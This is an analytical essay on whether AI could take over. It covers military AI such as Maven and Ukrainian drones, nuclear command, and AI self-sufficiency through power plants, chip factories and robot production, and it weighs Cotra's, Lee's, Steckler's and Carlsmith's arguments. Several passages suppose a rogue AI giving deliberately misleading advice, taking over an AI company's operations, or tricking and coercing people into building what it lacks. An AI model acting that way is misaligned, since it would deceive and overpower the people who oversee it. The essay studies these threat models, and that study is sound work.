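The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Steckler puts the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000, or about 340 a day. That is 7 percent of what Maven can reportedly process, so finding targets probably no longer limited the bombing. Aircraft, bombs and human approval still did. Steckler adds that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success and compares them with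 the huge number of bombing missions in Vietnam.

One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Newsweek reports that about 120 children were killed, while Steckler counts more than 175 dead, including teachers. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

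Maven reportedly included Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Amodei is probably right about the procedure, but his second statement makes the first less reassuring. If the head of the company doesn't know what its model contributed, outsiders can't tell how much was left for a person to decide. The time available for each decision matters too. At 5,000 targets a day, a new one comes up every 17 seconds, so fifty officers on duty around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each target, and ten would have less than three.

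Human approval protects against a rogue AI only if the people approving would notice a bad recommendation. If officers at Minab did approve the strike because their records were out of date, they lacked either the time or the information to check them. Deliberately misleading advice would presumably be harder to catch than an honest mistake.

Johnstone (2026), in *The Real Danger Of AI*, an opinion newsletter, relays a September CNN story about another mistake that people caught in time. An AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly described a Chinese ship as carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American aircraft were apparently already in the air, preparing to attack, when human intelligence exposed the error. The episode supports keeping people involved, but it also shows how far an armed force may go on a false report before anybody checks it.

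AI companies have sometimes refused military work, but this restraint has weakened, and one company's refusal does little to keep AI from the military if its competitors are willing to sell. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. It lifted its ban on AI for weapons in 2025. Steckler writes that Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed contracts without the guardrails Anthropic had demanded, which led to criticism and resignations.

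### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has advanced autonomous weapons more than any other war, but people still fly nearly all the drones there. According to Steckler's Carnegie study, Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day. Most are small, cheap machines that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is still recruiting, which suggests that software can't yet replace them.

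Both sides want more autonomy because they jam each other's radio signals. Software can now keep a drone on course toward a target the pilot has chosen, even after the connection fails. One Ukrainian company sells such software for about $300 per drone. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, although the strikes remain imprecise. Ukrainian units also avoid jamming without AI by connecting the drone to its pilot with a long fiber-optic cable.

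Steckler wrote on August 10 that all these systems still needed at least one human pilot. Two weeks later the *New York Times* reported an exception, a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system that exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6 and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) attributes the account to Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing such a case, but the wreckage is better evidence than an official's statement.

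Luke Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, writes that the drones in that attack were looking for fuel canisters and that their operators could no longer control them. One went off course and exploded near people running for shelter. He calls it the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians. A UN panel suggested in 2021 that a Turkish-made drone had attacked fighters in Libya in 2020 without an operator's help, but it did not establish whether anyone died.

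Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the drone used a small Nvidia computer that is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. Computing hardware is therefore not much of an obstacle to simple autonomous weapons, but it still limits better ones because a small drone can carry only so much weight and battery. Steckler reports that the best object-recognition models for such small computers do about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions. More capable models that can reason about a scene decide too slowly for battle.

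Enemies also try to fool the software. Both armies in Ukraine put out inflatable and plywood decoys, and US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. In January 2026 the head of a Ukrainian drone company called the state of swarming, in which drones coordinate with each other, "overstated".

A drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia would be of limited use to a rogue AI. Its software recognizes objects but does not make plans, and somebody has to launch it. Once it loses contact, neither its owner nor a distant AI can recall or redirect it.

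The larger danger is that autonomous weapons could make soldiers unnecessary. Seizing a country by force has always required many people to follow orders, and some coups have failed because the troops refused. Ukraine's 50,000 new pilots could also refuse orders. An army that replaced them with software would lose that protection against both a rogue AI and a human dictator.

### Who gives the orders

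Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, expects AI to change military command more than it changes drones. He said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that armies have squads, platoons and battalions mainly because of the limits of the human mind. No commander could give separate orders to 10,000 soldiers. An AI might be able to, and it could react to the enemy faster than any human staff.

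No government is known to have given an AI that kind of authority. The closest case is automatic ship defense, in which the crew lets a machine decide when to fire at incoming missiles. Lieutenant General Lawrence Ferguson, who commands the US Army's special operations forces, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that AI was no replacement for human decision-making. In 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthis, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based update because of doubts about using it in combat.

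Pentagon policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Its directive on them, issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Steckler notes that what counts as appropriate is largely subjective. As of August, the Trump administration had kept the directive, with an update due by September.

The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. An internal memo of November 30 sets a target for it to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Despite the name, nothing indicates that people will give up command of the organization to an AI. A single headquarters could adopt autonomous weapons faster than several competing services, but it could also impose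 the same safety rules on all of them if its leaders want to.

The deadline may slip, as it did for Replicator, a program through which the Pentagon promised in 2023 to field several thousand autonomous machines within two years. By August 2025 only hundreds had been delivered. Most were a single model that cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine, where drones that do similar work often cost less than $1,000.

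### Nuclear weapons

RAND's extinction study gave nuclear launch systems as an example of what an AI would have to control. Governments have been more careful with nuclear weapons than with any others. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either statement.

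No inspectors check these promises, and a later government could drop them. But the governments also have strong selfish reasons to keep them, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake or to take the decision away. Old equipment has probably helped as well. Steckler (2026) recalls in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that the Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019. Modern replacements are faster and easier to maintain, but their designers have to build in the isolation that very old machines tend to have by default.

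A person who controls a launch can still depend on a machine for the information used to decide. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. An AI that analyzed warnings might make fewer mistakes than Petrov's system, but an officer who had seen it get thousands of cases right might be slower to doubt it.

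Maas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they compared nuclear weapons with swarms of autonomous drones. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions. Drone swarms seemed unlikely to cause one in the near term because they would cost too much and factories could not make enough of them. They were much more worried about combining AI with nuclear weapons, and described six ways this could make escalation more likely. Their argument about production has since weakened, because Russia and Ukraine now each make millions of drones a year, though humans pilot nearly all of them.

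The pledges cover who decides to launch, which is the most important point for a takeover. They help less against a false warning that persuades people to launch, but a nuclear war would be a poor way to take over because it would wreck the power stations and factories an AI would need, unless the AI was already self-sufficient.

### Whether armed forces are handing over the means

Lee's argument about the atomic bomb assumed that an AI would have to build or steal an arsenal. Some who worry about takeover reply that it may not have to. Khursheed argued in August 2026 that armed forces are giving AI the means it would otherwise need to seize. Cotra, in a passage that Steckler quotes, describes one way this could happen. In this scenario, AI agents take over more and more of the work at an AI company, until a rogue group of them controls the company's operations and the development of later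 models. By then governments and armed forces may fully depend on those models.

On this view, the danger comes from competition. A country that keeps people involved in every decision will be slower than a rival that does not, and may feel it has to follow the rival's example. This could happen even if no country fully trusts AI, as long as countries fear losing to a rival more than they fear the AI.

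Steckler answered in October. He commanded a company in the US Army's aviation branch and is now a researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance. He thinks badly controlled AI is already dangerous when militaries use it, and that talk of robot armies may put off the officials who could address the danger.

Steckler's main point is about US military equipment, which is generally guarded and operated by people and not connected to the internet. The United States has more than 2 million troops, roughly 750 bases abroad in about 80 countries and territories, thousands of tanks and aircraft, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and guns. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

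He argues that the armed forces would therefore have to replace much of this equipment with machines that don't exist yet before an AI could take control of the military. Armed forces change too slowly for that to happen suddenly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made them obsolete. He also argues that each additional step a takeover requires makes the takeover less likely overall, but this depends on how the steps are related.

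The Carnegie study is the most detailed evidence on the speed of change. Steckler wrote it too, so it isn't an independent test of his argument, but it can show whether his own evidence supports him. He sorted the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, including technical problems, parts shortages, bureaucracy and human oversight, and interviewed officials, manufacturers and Ukrainian soldiers about them.

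Much of his evidence does support him. The US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. Starting in 2014, it spent about a decade trying to make Apache helicopters work with an aging drone called the Shadow. Some units went to war without their Shadows because they had better equipment available, yet the program lasted until 2025.

Other parts of the study are less reassuring. SpektreWorks, a company with possibly as few as fifteen employees, won a contract for a cheap attack drone in summer 2025, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. Ukraine has cut its approval time for new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent with a single memo. Steckler expects that a total war with a country such as China would reduce most of the barriers, starting with the political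 ones. Limits on parts and factories would take longest to ease, because starting a war does not end a shortage of chips and batteries.

Steckler's evidence comes mostly from decades in which the United States faced no serious threat to its survival, but Cotra and Khursheed worry most about a time of intense competition, when the barriers would be weakest. His case is therefore strong for the next few years of peace or limited war, but weaker for a long war between great powers.

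Other writers agree that change has been slow. The defense website War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon spent 18 months removing its own rules against AI adoption, but says AI use will stay confined to a few offices that adopted it early unless the Pentagon also builds up its workforce, policy and infrastructure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns that moving the Pentagon's AI leadership into its research office could create new delays. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) gives a deeper reason to expect delays, which is that commercial AI does well where institutions keep conditions fairly stable, and war lacks that stability.

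However, these obstacles slow changes to machines much more than changes to software. Within a few years Maven went from a trial to processing targets for a major war, while the armed forces' tanks and ships hardly changed. A helicopter company may be offline, but its commander still acts on intelligence and orders from a headquarters where AI is spreading fast. Steckler argues persuasively that a rogue AI could not take direct control of the US Army's equipment, but less persuasively that it would have little influence over how people use it. That influence is closer to what Cotra has in mind.

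Soldiers would still be an obstacle. They may believe a false report about a foreign ship, as the case of the Chinese vessel suggests, but they would be much more likely to question an order to turn on their own government. That protection should last as long as armies need large numbers of people. The Army's SkyFoundry program aims to produce and buy millions of drones within two to three years, and Steckler expects most of them to have human operators, alongside a much smaller number of large autonomous machines. If he is wrong about that proportion, his argument about crews will weaken quickly.

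### What governments have agreed

In 2023, António Guterres, who heads the United Nations, and Mirjana Spoljaric, who heads the Red Cross's international committee (ICRC), urged governments to agree on a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In August 2026, with no treaty in sight, they repeated the appeal and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people on their own, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

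Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional arms, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. On November 21, 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules. A group of experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The most important question, whether the rules will be binding, is still open, and governments will decide it only after the experts have finished. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report published by Chronicle.lu. The US preferred voluntary standards, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The conference's Swiss chair,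 Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant achievement, but the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (ICRC, 2026).

A UN treaty could limit how many autonomous weapons governments build, and so how many exist for anyone to misuse. A rule requiring a human operator for each weapon would also preserve soldiers' ability to refuse to use it. A treaty would not restrain a rogue AI directly, since an AI that ignored its developers would be unlikely to obey a treaty.

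Even a strong treaty might cover only part of military AI. Maven appears to fall outside the UN's definition of autonomous weapons because it leaves approval to a person, and so would an AI that only advised a general. Rules for those systems would have to come from elsewhere, such as national law or contracts between armed forces and AI companies.

Some observers and former officers want governments to consider negotiating a treaty outside the UN convention, so that no single country could block it. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in the 1990s and got a treaty within about a year, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

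## Running power plants, chip factories and repairs without people

An AI that commanded an army would still depend on people to generate its electricity and repair its computers. To do without them, it would have to be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, meaning it could survive and multiply with no humans left. In January 2026, Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly could not do this yet, but that they might be able to within five years and more likely than not would be able to within ten.

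At first the AIs could multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Eventually, though, they would need more chips, along with the mines, factories and power stations to make and power them. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and survive rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

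AIs that could do all this in principle might still depend on human crews to maintain the power stations. If everyone died then, the grid might fail before the AIs could build and deploy repair robots.

Self-sufficiency matters more for extinction than for takeover, because an AI that controlled living people could keep them working. Cotra adds that AIs might become self-sufficient partly by tricking or forcing people into building what the AIs lacked.

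In a later post at Planned Obsolescence, she describes a threshold called adequacy, which an industry reaches when its machines can produce anything at all without people. She thinks no major industry has reached it. An industry can automate 99 percent of its work and still fall short. Modern farms need far fewer workers than medieval ones did, but they would harvest nothing if all the remaining workers stopped. The next thresholds are parity, when losing the AIs would slow an industry more than losing the people, and then supremacy, when the industry would produce more without people.

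### Power stations and data centers

Cotra would like someone to map the whole AI supply chain and record what people and machines each do. In the meantime, staffing figures for individual sites give a rough idea.

Power stations need few people from day to day. Companies that build large gas-fired stations usually promise about 25 to 30 permanent jobs at a plant that can supply several hundred thousand homes. Nuclear plants need 500 to 800 workers each, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, an American industry group. Operators bring in around a thousand more for refueling every 18 to 24 months. Solar farms use no fuel and often have nobody on site.

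The growth of solar power since 2015 has weakened this bottleneck, because a data center with its own panels and batteries could run for a long time without fuel deliveries or long power lines. But inverters typically need replacing after 10 to 15 years, and most data centers still rely on the grid, which roughly 120,000 power-line workers maintain in the United States alone.

Data centers also run largely by themselves until something breaks. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled all but three of these interruptions without significant manual work, though it could not replace a broken chip.

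About 220 of the interruptions came from faults in the chips or their memory. Even if every one of those faults had been permanent, Meta would have lost about 9 percent of its chips a year, and half would still have worked after seven years. Older chips may fail faster, but pumps, fans and power supplies would probably fail before the chips did. An AI left alone would therefore probably need repair robots long before it needed a chip factory.

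### Mines

Mining companies have automated their most repetitive job, driving. In October 2015, Rio Tinto had 69 driverless trucks at its iron ore mines in Western Australia. By July 2024, the research company GlobalData had counted 2,080 at surface mines worldwide. Rio Tinto now runs driverless trains too, and its staff supervise much of the operation from Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away.

People still do the maintenance and much of the less predictable work. Rio Tinto planned a permanent workforce of about 600 for Gudai-Darri, a mine it opened in 2022 with driverless trucks, trains and drills.

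Iron is also one of the easier materials to replace if a mine closes, because many countries produce it. But chipmakers also need extremely pure quartz, which comes from very few places. When a hurricane stopped work at the most important quartz mines in September 2024, crews took about two weeks to restart production. They had to deal with whatever the storm had damaged, and nobody can program that kind of work in advance.

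### Chip factories

Chip factories were already highly automated in 2015. Vehicles on overhead rails carry sealed boxes of silicon wafers between machines, and people rarely touch a wafer. Yet TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024. That year, it said its first three factories in Arizona would create about 6,000 direct jobs.

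Much of that work is maintaining the machines. Samsung has set up a team to develop robots for its chip factories. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects the robots to start with preventive maintenance, such as cleaning machines and replacing worn parts before they fail, because it still depends heavily on engineers. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, describes the plan as an attempt to automate even the jobs that still need people.

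*Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) reports that Samsung wants unmanned factories by 2030 and connects the plan to a costly dispute over bonuses. *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* (Uko, 2026) reports that Samsung is also working with these two rivals on a common standard for charging robots. The three companies probably expect to buy a lot of robots, since they would otherwise have little reason to standardize the chargers.

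However, TecStudio's *Samsung e SK hynix podem precisar de 260 mil trabalhadores* (2026) reports that Samsung and SK hynix may need 260,000 workers for new factories by 2030. The South Korean government is considering training programs and bringing back retired specialists. The figure presumably includes construction workers, but it still makes a chip industry without people by 2030 look optimistic. Samsung's choice to start with maintenance also makes that date look optimistic, because maintenance is among the hardest work to automate.

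Chipmaking is also concentrated in a few places and companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group calculated in 2021 that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced processor chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on those chips, and it buys parts from about 5,000 suppliers. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make nearly all the memory chips that go with the processors.

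An AI trying to become self-sufficient would have only a few factories to automate, but those factories depend on thousands of smaller companies, many of which make things nobody else can. The AI would have to automate those companies as well or keep their staff working.

### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Lee expects AI to become self-sufficient far later than Cotra does. He gives less than a 10 percent chance that it will happen within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He also gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

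Cotra and Lee agree about more than one might expect from these numbers. Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doubts there will be enough good bodies for it to operate.

Cotra thinks poor control software is the main reason today's humanoids aren't very useful, as it was with self-driving cars. If she is right, better software would make existing robots much more valuable. Lee thinks the bodies are a problem too, especially the hands. He said dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is mostly physics, whereas picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force.

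In tests this autumn, general-purpose language models became the best robot controllers, which supports Cotra's view of the software. The tests don't show how much work current robot hands could do, because even the best models still fail at many of the tasks. Lee himself suggested that if robots were cheap and reliable enough, people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs so that clumsy robots could do most jobs.

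His other main worry is reliability. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week has to go back to the factory. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers can build airplanes that outperform birds in some ways but cannot build a bird. Figure's robots worked 1,250 hours at BMW, which is much longer than a week but far short of decades.

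Lee also expects scattered leftover jobs, like the one at the Chilean mine, to stay with people. He thinks companies will keep buying specialized machines for most of the work and hiring a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than a humanoid that can do everything. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over those remaining jobs. She points out that programmers first automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but then a single kind of model learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time.

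Her comparison is reasonable, but language models had an enormous amount of text to learn from, and copying them costs almost nothing. Even with a general-purpose robot design, someone would have to build enough robots to climb every telephone pole that needs climbing on a given day. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised a related difficulty. A company can earn a lot by automating chip production but may earn little by automating an obscure supplier of one component, and a self-sufficient AI would need that supplier too.

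The last major disagreement is about tacit knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra answered that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

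TSMC's move to Arizona is the closest thing to a real test. In 2023 it postponed the start of production there from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Bloomberg reported that by late 2024 the share of usable chips was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan. The case shows that experts can transfer this knowledge overseas within a few years if they go there themselves. In Lee's scenario there are no experts to ask, so an AI would be much better off if it had learned from them beforehand.

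### How long it would take to make 100 million robots

Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose factories make 10,000 robots this year and output doubles every year. If no robot ever wears out, the number working after *n* further years is:

10,000 × (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)

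This passes 100 million after 13 years. If each robot lasts only a year, the number working is that year's output, 10,000 × 2ⁿ, which passes 100 million after 14 years. If each lasts a week, only one fifty-second of the year's output is working at any time, so it takes 19 years.

The starting figure of 10,000 is already out of date. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 50,000 humanoids for the year. That looks about right, since the company's count for the first nine months was above 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Starting from 50,000 saves two or three years:

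| How long each robot lasts | Years to 100 million, starting at 10,000 a year | Years to 100 million, starting at 50,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Forever | 13 | 10 |
| One year | 14 | 11 |
| One week | 19 | 17 |

If robots last a year, the new starting point gives 2037, close to the end of Cotra's ten years. This calculation counts every humanoid shipped today as a working robot, so it doesn't confirm her forecast. Cotra pointed out to Lee that they disagree about whether current humanoids are good enough to count, and so about whether the doubling has begun.

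The starting number is uncertain. Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 humanoids for the first half of 2026. The research company IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026), while TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. However, a 25 percent error in the starting number changes the answer by only a few months.

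The growth rate matters much more. IDC expects annual robot shipments to pass 750,000 in 2030, up from 50,000 in 2026, which would require growth of about 97 percent a year, or nearly doubling annually. TechNode reports a more cautious projection of 60,000 in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, or growth of about 70 percent a year. At that rate, with robots that last a year, reaching 100 million would take 14 years instead of 11.

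Recent forecasts have tended to be too low. In June, Fortune (2026) cited a Morgan Stanley forecast of around 28,000 humanoid robot sales in China in 2026, but IDC counted more than 19,000 shipped there by the end of that month. IDC has since raised its own forecast for 2030 by about half.

Even so, a strong start is not a good reason to expect a new industry to keep doubling for more than a decade. One reason is that the formula leaves out materials. If each robot lasted a week, keeping 100 million of them working would require factories to make more than 5 billion a year, over fifty times the number of cars the world produces.

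It also leaves out demand. According to Counterpoint, more than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data. Only 13 percent, or about 3,000 machines, went to manufacturing. People will rent only so many robots for entertainment, so growth will soon depend on robots that can do ordinary jobs profitably. At the average price of about $30,000 implied by IDC's figures, 100 million robots would cost $3 trillion, although the average price fell by about a fifth in a year.

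The calculation also leaves out repair. Robots need technicians and spare parts throughout their lives, but the calculation treats each one as working perfectly until it is scrapped.

Industrial robotics is a mature industry. Factories now use 5 million robots, and the number grew by 9 percent in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, it would take another 35 years to reach 100 million. Lee's long forecast makes sense if the number of humanoids ends up growing at a similar rate, and Cotra's makes sense if it keeps growing as fast as it has this year.

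Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. Counterpoint expects shipments in 2026 to be about three times last year's, so by Lee's own test the evidence has shifted toward Cotra's view. He also wanted to see robots become cheaper and easier to repair, but so far only the cost has clearly improved.

### Robots that build more robots

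In the calculation above, people run the factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, considers what might happen if robots ran them instead. It describes three stages of industrial growth:

1. **AI-directed human labor.** People still do the physical work, but AI tells them how to do it better.
2. **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines take over all the physical work, including making more robots.
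3. **Nanotechnology.** Extremely small machines build things, and because small things are quicker to make, they multiply much faster.

Forethought estimates that autonomous factories might at first double the number of robots in about a year. One of its two methods compares the value of a factory's annual output with the value of its buildings and equipment. In American manufacturing in 2022, the ratio was about one to two, so factories that made only more factories would take roughly two years to double. Forethought shortens this estimate because very capable AI would run the factories better.

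The other method estimates how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive per hour would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. The robots would also have to build new factories, which is slow and expensive, and after several adjustments Forethought again estimates about a year. In an appendix, it says more cautiously that the first doublings would probably take a few years.

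Both methods assume robots that can do physical work as well as people, which Lee doubts. His point about durability is even more damaging here than in the calculation for 100 million robots. A robot that wore out after a week would have done about $4,600 worth of work, less than a twentieth of what it cost. Short-lived robots only delay the goal as long as people keep paying for replacements, but if the robots had to build their own, they would wear out faster than they could be replaced and eventually disappear.

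If the robots did last, growth could speed up, because manufacturers usually get better at making things as they make more of them. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. It suggests that the shortest possible doubling time might be days or weeks, since animals as complex as fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats can in about six weeks. Nobody knows how to build a machine that copies itself that quickly.

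Cotra finds it hard to put a very low probability on a superintelligent AI skipping ordinary robots and designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find some route to self-sufficiency, but thinks a wholly new kind of technology could take decades to develop.

### How many people an AI would still need

AI-directed human labor could start much sooner, because it needs only workers with cameras and earpieces, and better software. Forethought estimates that it might raise physical output about tenfold. Workers might become twice as productive with constant advice, better management might triple what firms produce, and people who lost office jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gains probably overstates the total, since the best firms owe part of their success to already having the best workers and equipment.

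Cotra and Lee disagree about whether an AI could eventually manage with only about a thousand such workers. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, and wants researchers to track how quickly the number falls. She argues that if it fell to the thousands, an AI would need only a small group of coerced or willing helpers.

Chipmaking still takes many people. TSMC and ASML together employ more than 120,000, not counting staff at their suppliers or at power stations. Many of those employees design new products, which an AI could take over without robots. The engineers who physically repair broken machines will be much harder to replace.

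## Whether several weakened barriers add up to a takeover

Over the past decade, AI has become much better at breaking into networks, controlling robots and designing experiments. These advances seem to make a takeover more likely, but if an AI has to get past every barrier, the strongest one limits the total risk. AI's dependence on repair engineers therefore matters, because one barrier that still holds can make up for several that have weakened.

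Suppose a takeover requires three barriers to fail, with chances of 10, 10 and 1 percent. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 percent. Now suppose the two weaker barriers deteriorate until each has a 90 percent chance of failing. The combined probability rises to 0.81 percent, which is 81 times as high but still small. It cannot exceed 1 percent unless the strongest barrier also weakens.

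*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a risk like this conjunctive, meaning that several conditions must all hold for the disaster to happen. The disaster is therefore no more likely than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive risk, any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. People who disagree about takeover often disagree about which description fits.

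### Many unlikely steps

Steckler, who doubts that an AI could take over armed forces, thinks the worst outcomes are improbable by default because many unlikely things would have to happen together. An AI would have to want to take over and be physically able to defeat or deter armed forces, and people would have to be careless enough to let it. RAND's four conditions would likewise all have to be met. Steckler accepts that no single obstacle is insurmountable, which makes it easy to dismiss each one as something a superintelligence could overcome. He adds that removing the physical bottlenecks would take a long time, during which people would become more alert to the danger.

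He gives no numbers, but Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated some in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith split the risk up to 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
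| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making AI that seeks power in unintended ways but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps multiply to about 5 percent. When he tried lower and higher values, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

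Physical barriers matter most in the fifth step, where costly damage turns into permanent loss of power. If weaker barriers doubled that step's probability from 40 to 80 percent, the total would double to about 10 percent. Even if the fifth step were certain, the total would be only 13 percent. The first two steps have arguably happened already, since AI agents can now break into a hardened test network by themselves and companies are competing to build better ones. Setting both to 100 percent gives a total of about 10 percent, or 20 percent if the fifth step's probability also doubles. On these numbers, the erosion of physical barriers matters a great deal but cannot by itself make a takeover likely.

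Carlsmith lists several ways a calculation like his can mislead. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the result. The conclusion can also be true if one of the steps is false, so his result is a lower bound. But he warns that using fewer steps can hide how many conditions an outcome requires, and some outcomes require many.

### When barriers fail together

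Carlsmith also warns that people may not adjust their estimates enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened. They then treat the steps as more independent than they are, which can greatly change the result.

If, hypothetically, three barriers each had a 20 percent chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent.

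Now suppose that a shared cause is present 20 percent of the time. Each barrier fails with a probability of 80 percent when the cause is present and 5 percent when it is absent. The chance that any one barrier fails is still 20 percent:

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20

But the chance that all three fail is now about 10 percent:

0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.10

| | Independent barriers | Barriers with a shared cause |
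|---|---|---|
| One particular barrier fails | 20% | 20% |
| Another fails, given that one has | 20% | 65% |
| The last fails, given that two have | 20% | 79% |
| All three fail | 0.8% | 10% |

Testing each barrier separately would give 20 percent in both cases and could not tell them apart, although the combined risk is almost 13 times as high in one as in the other. In the higher-risk case, multiplying the steps gives the right answer with 20, 65 and 79 percent, but not with 20 percent for all three.

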